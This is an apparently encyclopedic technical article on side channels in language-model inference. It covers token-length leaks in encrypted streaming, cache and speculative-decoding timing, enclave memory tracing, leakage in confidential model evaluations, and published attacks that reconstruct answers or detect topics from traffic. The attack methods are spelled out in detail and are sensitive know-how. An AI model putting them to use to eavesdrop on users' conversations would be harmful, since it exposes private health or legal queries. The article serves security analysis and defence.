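# Token-length, timing and memory side channels in language model inference

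## Tokens, streaming, caches and enclaves

A side channel in language model inference (running a trained model to produce answers) is a signal that reveals something about a prompt or an answer even though encryption hides the text. The signal may be the size of a network message, the time a server takes to reply, or the memory addresses a program touches. These signals come from ordinary engineering choices that make something visible from outside depend on the text. For example, servers send answers piece by piece so that users don't have to wait for the full answer, and they keep intermediate results to avoid computing them again.

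The problem matters most to services that promise users that not even the machine's operator can read what they send. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft, Meta and Google among the companies deploying such services. Meta uses its version for features such as summarising WhatsApp messages. The same hardware can also serve two parties who distrust each other, such as a developer who will not hand over a model and an evaluator who will not reveal the test questions.

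To see where the signals arise, suppose a user types "I have an itchy rash" and the model answers "Try applying some cream."

### From text to tokens

Language models work on tokens, which are pieces of text drawn from a fixed list and identified by number. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024), the source of both halves of the exchange, splits the user's sentence into five tokens, one per word. Tokens do not always match words. "Tokenize" may become "token" and "ize", a space usually belongs to the token after it, and a comma or full stop is usually a token of its own. Major vendors do not keep their tokenizers secret, so an outsider can work out how a given service would split any text.

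The server's ordinary processor, the CPU, splits the text into tokens almost entirely by looking things up in tables. Lee and colleagues illustrate the usual method, byte-pair encoding, with the word "BPE", writing the space before it as an underscore. The program first looks up the four single characters "_", "B", "P" and "E" in a vocabulary table. It then looks up each neighbouring pair in a second table, which lists the permitted merges and their ranks, and joins the pair with the lowest rank. The pair "_" and "B" merges first, at rank 426, and "P" and "E" merge on the next pass, at rank 1687. The table has no entry for joining "_B" and "PE", so the program stops with those two tokens. The text alone determines which table entries the program looks up and in what order, and a machine's operator can exploit that.

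### Prefill and decode

The model, which usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU), handles the prompt in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, drawing the *i*-th token from the distribution p(rᵢ | P, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁), where P is the prompt and r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁ are the answer tokens generated so far. A table then maps each token number back to text.

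Time to first token is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. Prefill accounts for most of it when the prompt is long. After that, tokens arrive at a roughly steady pace, so an answer of n tokens takes about

total time ≈ time to first token + (n − 1) × time per token,

and anyone who can time the whole reply can estimate n.

During both phases the model computes two lists of numbers for each token in each of its layers, a "key" and a "value", which the calculations for later tokens need. The key-value cache stores them so that the server does not have to compute them again at every step. It is large. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives its size for a text of ℓ tokens as

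M = 2 · L · ℓ · d · (h_kv / h) · b,

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the model, h_kv / h the share of its attention heads that keep their own keys and values, and b the number of bytes per stored number. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the formula comes to 128 KiB per token, or about 4 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how servers manage these caches, needs roughly 320 KiB per token.

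Prefix caching saves computation by reusing the key-value cache when a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one. This is common because many applications put the same long instructions before every user's question. The match has to start at the first token because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. According to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), the popular serving program vLLM splits prompts into blocks of 16 tokens by default, computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of each block, and reuses the blocks whose fingerprints it already holds. Two prompts that share their first 100 tokens would therefore share six blocks, or 96 tokens. The server skips prefill for those tokens, so the first token of the response arrives sooner. Another customer of the same server may be able to measure this difference.

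Speculative decoding speeds up token generation. A faster method drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them in a single step, keeping those before the first one it rejects. If the draft after "Try" is "applying some cream" and the main model accepts it all, the step produces at least three tokens. If it rejects "applying", the step produces only the main model's replacement. Predictable text therefore comes out faster than surprising text, and *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) lists both speculative decoding and cache sharing among the sources of timing that varies with the data.

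### Why encryption keeps length

Most chat services stream their output, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. The text travels between server and user under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" web addresses. TLS encrypts data in units called records, but leaves each record's length unencrypted in its header so that the receiver can find where the record ends.

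That length follows the length of the text closely. McDonald and Bar Or write the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C,

where the ciphertext is the encrypted data, the plaintext is the original, and C is a small constant. One widely used cipher, AES-128-GCM, produces a ciphertext exactly 16 bytes longer than its plaintext, as McGrew (2008) specified in *RFC 5116*. Version 1.3 of TLS adds one more byte to mark the type of content, so with this cipher C is 17. Some older ciphers worked in whole blocks, typically of 16 bytes, and rounded every message up to the next multiple, which would have blurred differences of a few letters. The ones in TLS 1.3 do no such rounding.

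If the server puts each token of "Try applying some cream." in a record of its own, the records have these sizes:

| Token | Bytes of text, with any leading space | Bytes after encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Try | 3 | 20 |
| applying | 9 | 26 |
| some | 5 | 22 |
| cream | 6 | 23 |
| . | 1 | 18 |

Somebody on the same wireless network sees only the right-hand column, but can subtract 17 from each entry to get the token lengths 3, 9, 5, 6 and 1. A real service wraps each token in fixed text, which makes the constant larger, but an attacker can learn the constant by opening an account and examining replies whose content they know. Weiss and colleagues found that some services instead resend the whole answer so far with every new token. The lengths would then be 3, 12, 17, 23 and 24, and subtracting each from the next gives the same sequence.

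Streaming the answer token by token shows an observer five lengths in order, whereas a single record would show only one, 41 bytes, which thousands of sentences share. The five lengths still don't identify the text, because "Ask somebody else first." has exactly the same pattern. To choose between the two sentences, an attacker needs some idea of what an assistant is likely to write.

These leaks reflect a documented limit of TLS, not a flaw in the cipher. The Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF (2024), which writes the standard, said in a draft of the current version that TLS "does not hide the length of the data it transmits". The finished version came out in July 2026, as the RFC Editor announced in *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026). The protocol lets a sender add padding, meaningless zero bytes inside the encrypted part, where an observer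 cannot tell them from content. It leaves the application to decide when to pad and by how much.

### Enclaves, confidential GPUs and attestation

TLS protects text on its way to the server, but the text must be decrypted there before the model can use it, and on an ordinary machine the host can then read it. The host is the machine's operator together with its control software, including the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that the host can read the model's weights as well as the user's prompts and answers. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and its owner may want to keep them secret.

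An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an area of the machine that the hardware isolates from the host. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys the host never holds, and detects attempts to alter that memory. The host still starts the enclave, gives it processor time and carries its network traffic.

Earlier enclaves such as Intel's SGX protected a single program and slowed down when it needed a lot of memory, so they were poorly suited to language models. A confidential virtual machine is an enclave that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, and can use terabytes of memory. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

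Large models also need a GPU. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) reports that a request to a model of 8 billion parameters takes about 11 seconds on a CPU inside TDX, against 0.4 seconds on an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. NVIDIA offers this mode on its Hopper and Blackwell chips. The GPU starts up in a protected state and exchanges only encrypted data with the confidential virtual machine. On Blackwell machines with several GPUs, the links between the GPUs carry encrypted data too. Lee and colleagues treat the GPU's own memory as inside the protected boundary because it sits in the same package as the chip.

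Protection now need not slow inference much. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. Throughput fell by about 1–3% when they had configured the software well, and by 30–40% with standard configurations. They measured only the slowdown and assumed that the security guarantee holds.

Attestation gives a remote user reason to believe that the enclave exists and runs the right program. At launch, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the program they expect, and only then sends anything secret. A GPU in confidential mode produces its own signed report and releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the checks succeed. In the two-party case,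 the developer can make the same check before loading the weights, and the evaluator can make it before loading the questions, so neither has to trust the other or the host about which code will handle the weights and questions.

Attestation identifies the code that is running, but that code may still leak information through its timing or traffic. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* makes the same reservation, stating that attestation puts no bound on leakage through the processor or the network.

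### Side channels and independence

It helps to state the idea of a side channel a little more exactly. Let S be the secret, for example the answer the model gives, and let O be everything an observer can record: sizes, times, the number of messages, the addresses of memory accesses. O is a side channel for S if its probabilities change with S, that is, if for some observation o and two possible secrets s and s′

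P(O = o | S = s) ≠ P(O = o | S = s′).

The principle behind every defence is the reverse case. Suppose that P(O = o | S = s) is the same for every secret s. It then equals the overall probability P(O = o), and Bayes' rule gives

P(S = s | O = o) = P(O = o | S = s) · P(S = s) / P(O = o) = P(S = s).

If an observable does not depend on the secret, seeing it does not change what an observer believes about the secret, regardless of their computing power or method of analysis.

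The condition is strict, as the rash example shows. Suppose the server adds a random number of bytes, from 0 to 15, to each token. The record for the full stop then has 18 to 33 bytes, and the record for "applying" has 26 to 41. A 20-byte record cannot be "applying", and a 38-byte record cannot be the full stop. The noise makes the observer less certain on average, but size still depends on content. If the server instead pads every token to 32 bytes, every record has 49 bytes, and the observer learns nothing from size as long as no token is longer than 32 bytes.

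The observer can still count five records and time the gaps between them. A defence that fixes one observable leaves the others unchanged, but independence has to hold for everything in O jointly.

Engineers often accept a slightly weaker condition, in which the observations may differ but no feasible computation can tell them apart. Lee and colleagues' defence for the tokenizer meets this condition by using oblivious RAM, a way of storing a table so that any two lookup sequences of the same length leave traces an observer cannot distinguish. The observer can still see the length of the sequence. Ordinary encryption has the same limitation, since it makes two messages indistinguishable only when they have the same length.

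## Deciding who can observe what once the enclave encrypts

Whether a signal leaks depends on who can record it. A person on the user's wireless network can measure message sizes but not memory addresses, while the company that runs the machine can measure both. The first step in judging a confidential service is therefore to list each observer along with O, everything that observer can record.

### Four observers

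A network eavesdropper anywhere along the route, such as on a shared wireless network or at an internet provider, can see the size, time and direction of every encrypted record and the network addresses at both ends. A reseller that passes encrypted prompts to another company's enclave can see the same information. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, points out that the reseller also handles any data sent outside the encryption.

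Another customer of the same server cannot see anybody else's messages, but can send prompts and time the replies. A reply may start early because the server has already processed the same opening words for someone else, or late because the server is busy. Cloud customers can sometimes also run a program on the same physical processor. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) warn in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of enclaves for AI agents, that such a customer may be able to observe a model's memory accesses even when the model runs inside an enclave.

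The host carries all the enclave's traffic, so it can record what an eavesdropper records, without the random delays the network adds. It also manages the enclave's memory. When the model runs on a GPU, the host can usually see the timing and size of encrypted transfers between the CPU and GPU. It can also open an account and time replies to its own prompts.

Somebody with physical access, such as a data centre technician, can attach instruments to the machine. *Security Model*, which describes an enclave service sold by the AI company Cohere, lists measuring power use and electromagnetic emissions, and probing opened chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) adds cold boot attacks, in which the attacker forces a restart and reads what remains in the memory chips. Memory encryption helps against cold boot attacks. It also means that a probe on the wires between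 processor and memory would pick up only encrypted data, although the memory addresses are generally sent unencrypted.

The host is in a stronger position than the eavesdropper, in a sense that one can state exactly. Let I(S; O) be the average amount by which seeing O reduces uncertainty about the secret S. The eavesdropper's record of the server's replies, O_net, is the host's record with parts missing and some delay added. If that delay has nothing to do with the secret, then

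I(S; O_net) ≤ I(S; O_host),

because no processing of a record can add information about S to it. A defence that leaves the host with nothing also leaves the eavesdropper with nothing. The reverse does not hold, so a service that passes a test on the network may still leak to its own operator.

### What encryption removes and what it leaves

The table below assumes that encryption runs from the user's device to the inside of the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe services that decrypt the prompt outside the enclave and then forward it, which lets the service provider read it.

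| Signal | Network eavesdropper | Another customer | Host | Physical access | Effect of enclave encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and weights in memory | No | No | No | Only by defeating the hardware | Removes it: memory holds only encrypted data |
| Debugger access | No | No | No | No | Removes it: the hardware blocks debuggers unless someone starts the enclave in debug mode |
| Message size | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Leaves it: encrypted data is as long as the original plus a constant |
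| Total time | Yes | Faintly, when their own requests slow down | Yes | Yes | Leaves it: a long answer still takes longer |
| Accepted drafts | Yes, if the server streams | Faintly at most | Yes | Yes | Leaves it: tokens accepted together still come out together |
| Cache hits | Sometimes, from a short wait for the first token | Yes, by timing their own prompts | Yes | Sometimes | Leaves it: the program inside the enclave reuses the cache |
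| Memory addresses | No | Only with a program on the same processor | Yes | Partly | Leaves it: encryption covers what memory holds, not which part the program touches |

The enclave removes the two signals that would reveal the text directly but leaves all five indirect ones. It also makes the indirect signals more important, because an operator who could read the prompt would have no reason to measure how long the answer took.

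Operators can keep some signals from some observers without padding. Cohere runs each customer's service on hardware that no other customer uses, which removes other customers as observers. A server that sends the whole answer in one message hides accepted drafts from anyone watching the network, except for their effect on the total time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership* presents OpenPCC, a standard that instead makes customers anonymous, so that timing, payments and other metadata do not lead back to a person. That helps a member of the public with an embarrassing question, but the signals still depend on the text, and anonymity does little for two organisations that already know each other.

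### What makers and laboratories leave out of their promises

Chip makers promise that the host cannot read the enclave's memory, but not that it cannot watch how the enclave uses that memory. Both large makers said so in spring 2026, after researchers presented TDXRay, a tool that lets a malicious host trace the memory accesses of a machine protected by Intel TDX. Intel's April statement, *TDXRay* (2026), describes the attack as relying on "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources such as caches. Intel announces no patch in the statement, but says that software inside the enclave can prevent the attack if developers follow the company's guidance on side channels.

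AMD followed with its bulletin, *TDXRay* (2026), on 12 May. The company classes all the techniques as "already known, documented, and out-of-scope behaviors" under the SEV-SNP threat model, and concludes that the work reveals no new vulnerability in its products. It advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secret data, and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets "where appropriate".

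Service operators cannot rely on attestation to rule out this risk. A processor with the newest firmware permits the same observation as an older one, so a user who checks the firmware version learns nothing about the risk. Protection has to come from the developers who write the software inside the enclave, and few of them wrote it with such an observer in mind. Cryptographers have long written constant-time code, but the usual tokenizer makes text-dependent lookups, which AMD tells developers to avoid.

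The white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs dates from June 2025, before these statements. Anthropic's reasons for building such systems are to protect model weights from theft and to prove that user data stays private. The threat model covers the model owner, the data owner and the service provider, each of which may treat the other two as attackers. An attacker may fully control every machine outside the enclave and all network and storage resources. The enclave reaches the outside world only through a tunnel that the host provides. Under these assumptions, an attacker could observe everything in the host column of the table.

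In their white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic sort the risks by origin. They call a risk "introduced" if it comes from the way someone builds the service, and "systemic" if it comes from the underlying hardware and software. Side channels in the processor and the GPU count as systemic, as do physical attacks. Some systemic risks may be out of scope, but they don't specify which. Their main remedy is to watch for published vulnerabilities and install patches promptly. That works for a flaw the maker intends to fix, but not for behaviour that Intel permits and AMD treats as out of scope. In one passage, they also list "protections against side-channel attacks" among the things hardware isolation provides, which is a more optimistic view than the chip makers take.

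Message sizes and reply times would belong with the introduced risks, because the service's designer decides whether to stream and whether to pad. The white paper's discussion of intercepted traffic covers unencrypted protocols and failed certificate checks, but not what an attacker can learn from the size and timing of correctly encrypted messages.

Cohere discloses more. Its list of residual risks includes hardware side channels, attacks that need deep physical access, and the observation of "timing, sizes, the model being called". Customers can learn from the list that these leaks remain, but not how much they reveal.

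OpenAI also began testing a feature called Private Inference with a small group of customers on 25 November, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). The feature combines confidential computing with verifiable controls to isolate customer data while the model runs. Miller notes that white papers from OpenAI and Anthropic preceded the test. OpenAI had already promised eligible customers in August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), that it does not keep their prompts or answers after processing a request. Promises about storage and isolation concern the content of a conversation, so a customer has to ask separately about each of the five indirect signals.

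There is a reasonable case for giving side channels low priority. The breaches at enclave-based providers that Miller describes came through misconfigured or vulnerable software, which is usually easier to exploit. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose definition Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, requires only that breaking in not be "an economically or logically viable attack". By that standard, a hardware maker can fairly leave the probing of opened chips out of its threat model. The argument is much weaker for message sizes, which anyone on the network path can record at almost no cost and without touching the server.

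Researchers had not filled the gap either. In May 2026, Forough and colleagues listed resistance to side channels as one of nine security goals for AI agents. They judged that nobody had systematically studied the leakage specific to language models in enclaves, such as that from key-value cache access or speculative decoding. Work since then has been uneven. *SparSEEty* (August 2026) is about extracting tokens from servers that exploit sparsity by skipping calculations a particular input does not need. *SpliTEE* (September 2026), a design that pairs a CPU enclave with an unprotected GPU, acknowledges that side channels and the metadata exchanged with the host may reveal information, but declares defences against side channels out of scope.

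### Three roles in a confidential evaluation

Suppose one company owns a model, another organisation owns a set of test questions, and one of them or a third party runs the machine. The model and the questions must both be kept secret. If the parties have agreed to release only an overall score, the individual answers must be kept secret too.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure for this case in *Attestable Audits*. The enclave starts from a published image, creates a fresh pair of keys and attests to both. The model's owner and the auditor check the attestation. The owner then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and the scoring code. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and releases a single aggregate result, with an attestation that ties the result to fingerprints of the model, the questions and the code. The prototype ran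 on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave product, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model compressed to 4 bits per weight.

The threat model covers network attackers and "physical and privileged" attackers, whose abilities explicitly include side-channel attacks. The design defends against the second group with isolation and full memory encryption, which keep attackers from reading the data but not from timing the work or tracing addresses. It therefore has no specific defence against the side-channel attacks included in its threat model.

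The design itself closes several leaks. An eavesdropper sees two large uploads and one small result, because the questions do not cross the network one at a time. When members of the public later use the audited model, each session gets a new enclave with empty memory, so nobody can probe a cache that an earlier user filled.

The host can still time the run and might infer the lengths of the answers. Schnabl and colleagues found that most answers to multiple-choice questions were five tokens long, four for formatting and one for the letter. Summaries had a median of 38 tokens. In a test with toxic prompts, the lengths fell into two clusters, one consisting of refusals and very short explanations. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, so five tokens would take about 3 seconds and 38 tokens about 21. A host that can tell where one answer ends and the next begins could identify the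 kind of test and estimate how often the model refused. It could not tell an A from a D by length, because every letter is one token.

Even the total running time can give away a score. Suppose the model refuses a fraction f of the questions, refusals average r tokens, and other answers average c tokens. The average over all answers is then

m = f · r + (1 − f) · c, which gives f = (c − m) / (c − r).

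If a model answers 500 questions at 1.84 tokens per second and generation lasts about four and a half hours, it has produced roughly 30,000 tokens, so m = 60. With illustrative values of r = 20 and c = 220, f = 0.8. The host can therefore estimate, without seeing any answers, that the model refused about 80% of the prompts. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the guesses for r and c, but a host that has run similar models can guess them fairly well.

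How useful a leak is depends on who runs the machine. A model's owner could train on leaked test questions to raise the model's score. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a private testing system built to prevent this contamination. An owner who also hosts the test can run a suspected question on a copy of the model and compare the length of the answer with the length observed during the test. If a wrong guess matches one length with probability 1/50, and the lengths are independent, five wrong guesses all match with probability (1/50)⁵, or about 1 in 312 million. Settings that make a test reproducible, such as the fixed random seed and low randomness in the *Attestable Audits* prototype, make the comparison more reliable. A host that can trace the tokenizer's memory accesses may not need to guess the questions.

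When the owner of the questions runs the machine, the model is the secret at risk. The size of the encrypted upload reveals the model's approximate size. A file of about 4 GB, for example, could hold 8 billion 4-bit weights. The time per token and the pattern of memory use hint at the number and width of the layers, architectural details that Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a model's owner may want to hide. The weights themselves are harder to get this way, because a model that uses every weight for every token accesses the same addresses whatever values the weights have. Physical attacks are a greater worry for the weights, and the white paper cites a RAND report that calls for enclaves with physical protection around the most dangerous models. The owner of the questions could also time individual answers to learn more about the model's behaviour than the agreed score reveals.

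A third-party host starts with neither the model nor the questions, but it sees the sizes of both uploads and the timing of the whole run. On its own it can learn less from these than the model's owner could, unless the model is also sold publicly, in which case it can test guesses just as the owner can. It can also keep its recordings and later give them to the owner, who can analyse them as if they had run the machine themselves. A neutral host therefore protects the questions only as long as it does not collude with anyone.

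*TRUCE* supports five arrangements, which differ in whom the parties trust. They can trust the model's owner, the owner of the questions or a third party, or they can trust no one and use either an enclave or cryptography. Rajore and colleagues state that no one can access the enclave, not even the service that hosts it, and they do not discuss side channels. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the enclave increased the time per question by about 1%, from 0.0530 to 0.0535 seconds.

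The cryptographic option, secure multi-party computation, removes the need for an untrusted host. Each side keeps its secret on its own machine, and the two machines compute the result together by exchanging messages that look random. With this method, the same test took 12.3 seconds per question, about 230 times as long as in the enclave, and the machines exchanged roughly 39 GB per question. Both sides must also know the model's architecture, and the most efficient versions assume that both follow the protocol.

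## Reading topics and text from the sizes of streamed tokens

Anyone who records a streamed answer on its way to the user can recover a list of its token lengths. The list reveals more when fewer plausible answers share it. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues showed that a language model trained on such lists could often guess what an assistant had written. Later attacks were designed to recognise only the topic, which takes less detail and works on more services.

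### Extracting the lengths

The attacker first has to find the answer in a recording of all traffic to and from the user's device. Weiss and colleagues kept only traffic that came from the assistant's known network addresses and used the service's protocol. They then looked for the pattern that marks the start and end of each service's answers. ChatGPT, for example, sent a fixed 4,200 bytes of other data before the answer, and its last message was 71 bytes longer than expected. An attacker can learn such patterns by using their own account.

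All four attacked services re-sent the whole answer so far with each new token, so the attacker had to subtract each message's size from the next one's to get the new token's length. ChatGPT's website used QUIC, a transport protocol that split any message above 1,172 bytes into several packets and added 28 bytes to each. A message of 2,000 bytes arrived as one packet of 1,200 bytes and another of 856. The attacker could reverse the split because it always followed the same rule.

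The next step is to cut the list into sentences. Word tokens normally include a leading space, so even "a" has length 2, and a length of 1 is almost always punctuation. The main exception is a one-letter word at the start of an answer, such as "I". Weiss and colleagues cut the list at every 1 and merged any piece of fewer than ten tokens with the next. The resulting segments roughly matched sentences and averaged 17.5 tokens.

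### How far the lengths narrow the text

Suppose the answer is "You may have a virus." and each word is one token. The lengths are 3, 4, 5, 2, 6 and 1. The attacker can tell that the last token is punctuation and that the fourth is almost certainly "a" or "I". If they have also guessed the opening words "You may have", they might consider eight endings:

| Ending | Lengths of its two words |
|---|---|
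| a cold, a rash | 2, 5 |
| a virus, a fever | 2, 6 |
| an injury | 3, 7 |
| an allergy | 3, 8 |
| an infection | 3, 10 |
| the flu | 4, 4 |

If the eight endings are equally likely, the attacker begins with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. Four endings have unique length patterns, and the other four form two pairs, each sharing a pattern. The lengths therefore identify the ending half the time and otherwise leave two candidates, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is 0.5 bits, so the lengths supply 2.5 of the 3 bits.

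An attacker who has not guessed the opening has a much harder task, because the same six lengths fit both "You can keep a horse." and "She now owns a hotel." Weiss and colleagues note that English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so "She has a ___ and a ___", with one blank for each length, has at least 880 × 905 = 796,400 completions.

Bayes' rule shows what the attacker needs in order to choose among them. Let t be the observed list of lengths and r a text that fits it. Then

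P(r | t) = P(r) / Σ P(r′),

where the sum runs over every text r′ that fits t. The lengths rule out all other texts, but P(r), the probability that an assistant would write r in the first place, decides among those that remain. Context also changes that probability. If the next sentence seems to be "Rest and drink plenty of water.", the horse and the hotel become very unlikely, but "virus" and "fever" remain about equally plausible. An attacker can therefore be sure of the topic and still get the key word wrong.

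### Training a model to guess the words

A language model can estimate P(r) well because it learns which texts are likely. In an account from Ben-Gurion University, Yisroel Mirsky, one of the four researchers, compared the task to the television game *Wheel of Fortune*. In his version, the player must fill in a whole paragraph without seeing any letters, but has watched many earlier games.

The team treated the task as translation. They took T5, a ready-made language model suited to translation, and added a new symbol to its vocabulary for each token length. They then trained it on lists of lengths paired with the correct text. For "I need more details about your rash." the list was 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1. One copy of the model learned to reconstruct the first segment of an answer from its lengths alone, and a second learned to reconstruct each later segment from its lengths and the text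 of the segment before. In an attack, each copy makes several guesses and keeps the one with the highest confidence score.

The training data came from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-4. The team used the first answer from each of about 570,000 conversations and held back 10,000 answers for testing. To limit overlap with the training data, they removed test prompts that began with the same eight words as a training prompt or contained all the same words. Training the two copies took about 2 days and 10 days on an NVIDIA workstation GPU, so the attack does not require a large organisation's resources.

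### How much text the attack recovered

Weiss and colleagues scored each guess by how similar its meaning was to the original's, with 1 being a perfect match. They counted a score above 0.9 as an accurate reconstruction and a score above 0.5 as revealing the topic. They used 0.5 after 100 people had judged 50 pairs of sentences and mostly agreed that pairs scoring above it revealed the topic.

| Part of the answer | Topic revealed | Accurate reconstruction | Every character correct |
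|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 52.8% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| First two segments | 44.8% | 20.0% | 6.5% |
| First five segments | 38.5% | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| Whole answer | 38.0% | 8.8% | 1.1% |

The 27% and 53% figures apply only to first segments, although the paper's abstract gives them as shares of an assistant's responses and other authors often repeat them that way. The published version of the paper replaced an early version's 29% and 55% with these figures.

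The threshold for counting a topic as recovered is also generous. One guess that passed, with a score of 0.53, had "weight loss and inflammation" where the original had "mental focus and productivity". Another correctly recovered that alcohol can harm something, but had "sleep patterns" in place of "liver function". Either guess would give an eavesdropper some idea of what somebody is asking about, but the second would mislead one who wanted the diagnosis.

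First segments were the easiest to reconstruct because assistants open their answers with stock phrases, such as "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for...". These openings often repeat the subject of the question, so they can reveal the topic on their own. Reconstructing the rest of the answer also depends on the first segment, because the second copy of the model uses each guess as context for the next. When the first segment scored above 0.6, the attack generally succeeded on the whole answer.

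The attack's success depended heavily on knowing the assistant's style. A model trained on GPT-4's own answers revealed the topic of 53% of first segments, while one trained on ordinary web text did so for only 5%. The success rate also fell from 53% to 28% when the team asked GPT-4 about topics missing from the training conversations. An attacker interested in one subject can avoid much of this loss by collecting answers about it in advance.

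Weiss and colleagues found that most of the assistants they examined leaked token lengths, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, while Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot did not. They then ran the full attack on encrypted traffic from four services. It revealed the topic of 53% of first segments from custom assistants in OpenAI's marketplace, 41% from Microsoft's Copilot, 38% from ChatGPT in a browser and 18% from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. At busy times, when servers sometimes grouped tokens, the rate for Copilot fell to 30% and the rates for the two OpenAI assistants fell by about 3 percentage points.

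The attack on Copilot used models trained only on GPT-4's answers, and Copilot ran on GPT-4. The team took the attack's success as a sign that the method transfers between assistants, but it is weak evidence about assistants built on a different model.

### Recognising a topic without the words

An eavesdropper looking for people who discuss a forbidden subject doesn't need their exact words. In November 2025, McDonald and Bar Or published *Whisper Leak*, an attack meant to detect whether a conversation is about a target topic. It uses the sequence of record sizes and the gaps between the records' arrival times, without first recovering individual tokens.

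They chose the legality of money laundering as the target topic and had a language model write 100 phrasings of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?". They asked each of 28 commercial models every phrasing 100 times, for 10,000 target conversations per model. For comparison, they asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They shuffled all the questions and inserted extra spaces at random so that a server could not answer faster by reusing work from an earlier copy. They also set the models to vary their answers.

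McDonald and Bar Or trained three kinds of classifier on the recordings: LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step; and DistilBERT, a small language model. For DistilBERT, they sorted the sizes and times into 50 ranges each and gave every range its own symbol. Each classifier received sizes alone, times alone or both. They held back all recordings of 20 phrasings for testing, so the classifier had to recognise wordings of the question that were not in its training data.

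A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the attacker raises an alarm when the score passes some threshold. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of target conversations that set off an alarm. Lowering the threshold increases recall but usually reduces precision. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, summarises all thresholds in one number:

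AUPRC = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr,

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. A perfect classifier scores 100%. One that scores conversations at random gets roughly the share of targets in the test data. McDonald and Bar Or give 50% as the level for guessing, but their mix of 10,000 target conversations and 11,716 others puts it nearer 46%.

The paper reports that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but its results table shows 13 models at 98.0% or more and 17 above 97%. The difference hardly affects the conclusion. Google's Gemini models scored 82–84% and Amazon's Nova models 71–78%. The table below gives the best classifier's AUPRC for five of the models.

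| Model | Sizes only | Times only | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.6% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Nova Pro | 74.9% | 57.6% | 77.5% |

Sizes carried nearly all the information when the server sent tokens one at a time, as Mistral's and OpenAI's did. Claude 3 Haiku's server sent about 6 tokens per message, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's sent about 55. For these two models, times were about as informative as sizes, and for Claude, using both was clearly better than using either alone.

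### Finding one conversation in 10,000

Almost half the conversations in this experiment were about the target topic. In real traffic hardly any would be, and most alarms could then be false even if the classifier rarely made mistakes. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for each target. If f is the share of other conversations that set off a false alarm, then

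precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 · f).

At a recall of 50%, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give a precision of 0.5%, or about 200 false alarms for each correct detection. The projected precision was 100% for 17 models at a recall of 5–20%, and for eight of them it was still 100% at a recall of 50%. For Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Nova models, it was below 1% at every recall level. Microsoft, where both researchers work, concluded on its security blog that an eavesdropper could flag conversations with almost no false alarms. It added that the figures were projections, limited by the amount and variety of the test data.

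That limit is severe. For four models, the projected precision at 50% recall is 10.5%, the value the formula gives for one false alarm among about 2,343 conversations. Since 2,343 is a fifth of 11,716, the test set probably contained that many unrelated questions. If so, a projected precision of 100% means that none of them set off a false alarm. A single false alarm would have cut the figure to about 10% at 50% recall, or about 1% at 5% recall.

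Zero false alarms in 2,343 conversations is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 / 2,343, or 0.13%. In real traffic where one conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic, that rate would produce 13 false alarms per 10,000 conversations and, at 20% recall, a precision of only 1.5%. Similar results across many models make a rate that high less likely, but a test of this size cannot establish a rate as low as 1 in 10,000. Even 1.5% precision would be useful to a government able to follow up, because one flagged conversation in 65 would concern the topic, compared with one in 10,000 overall.

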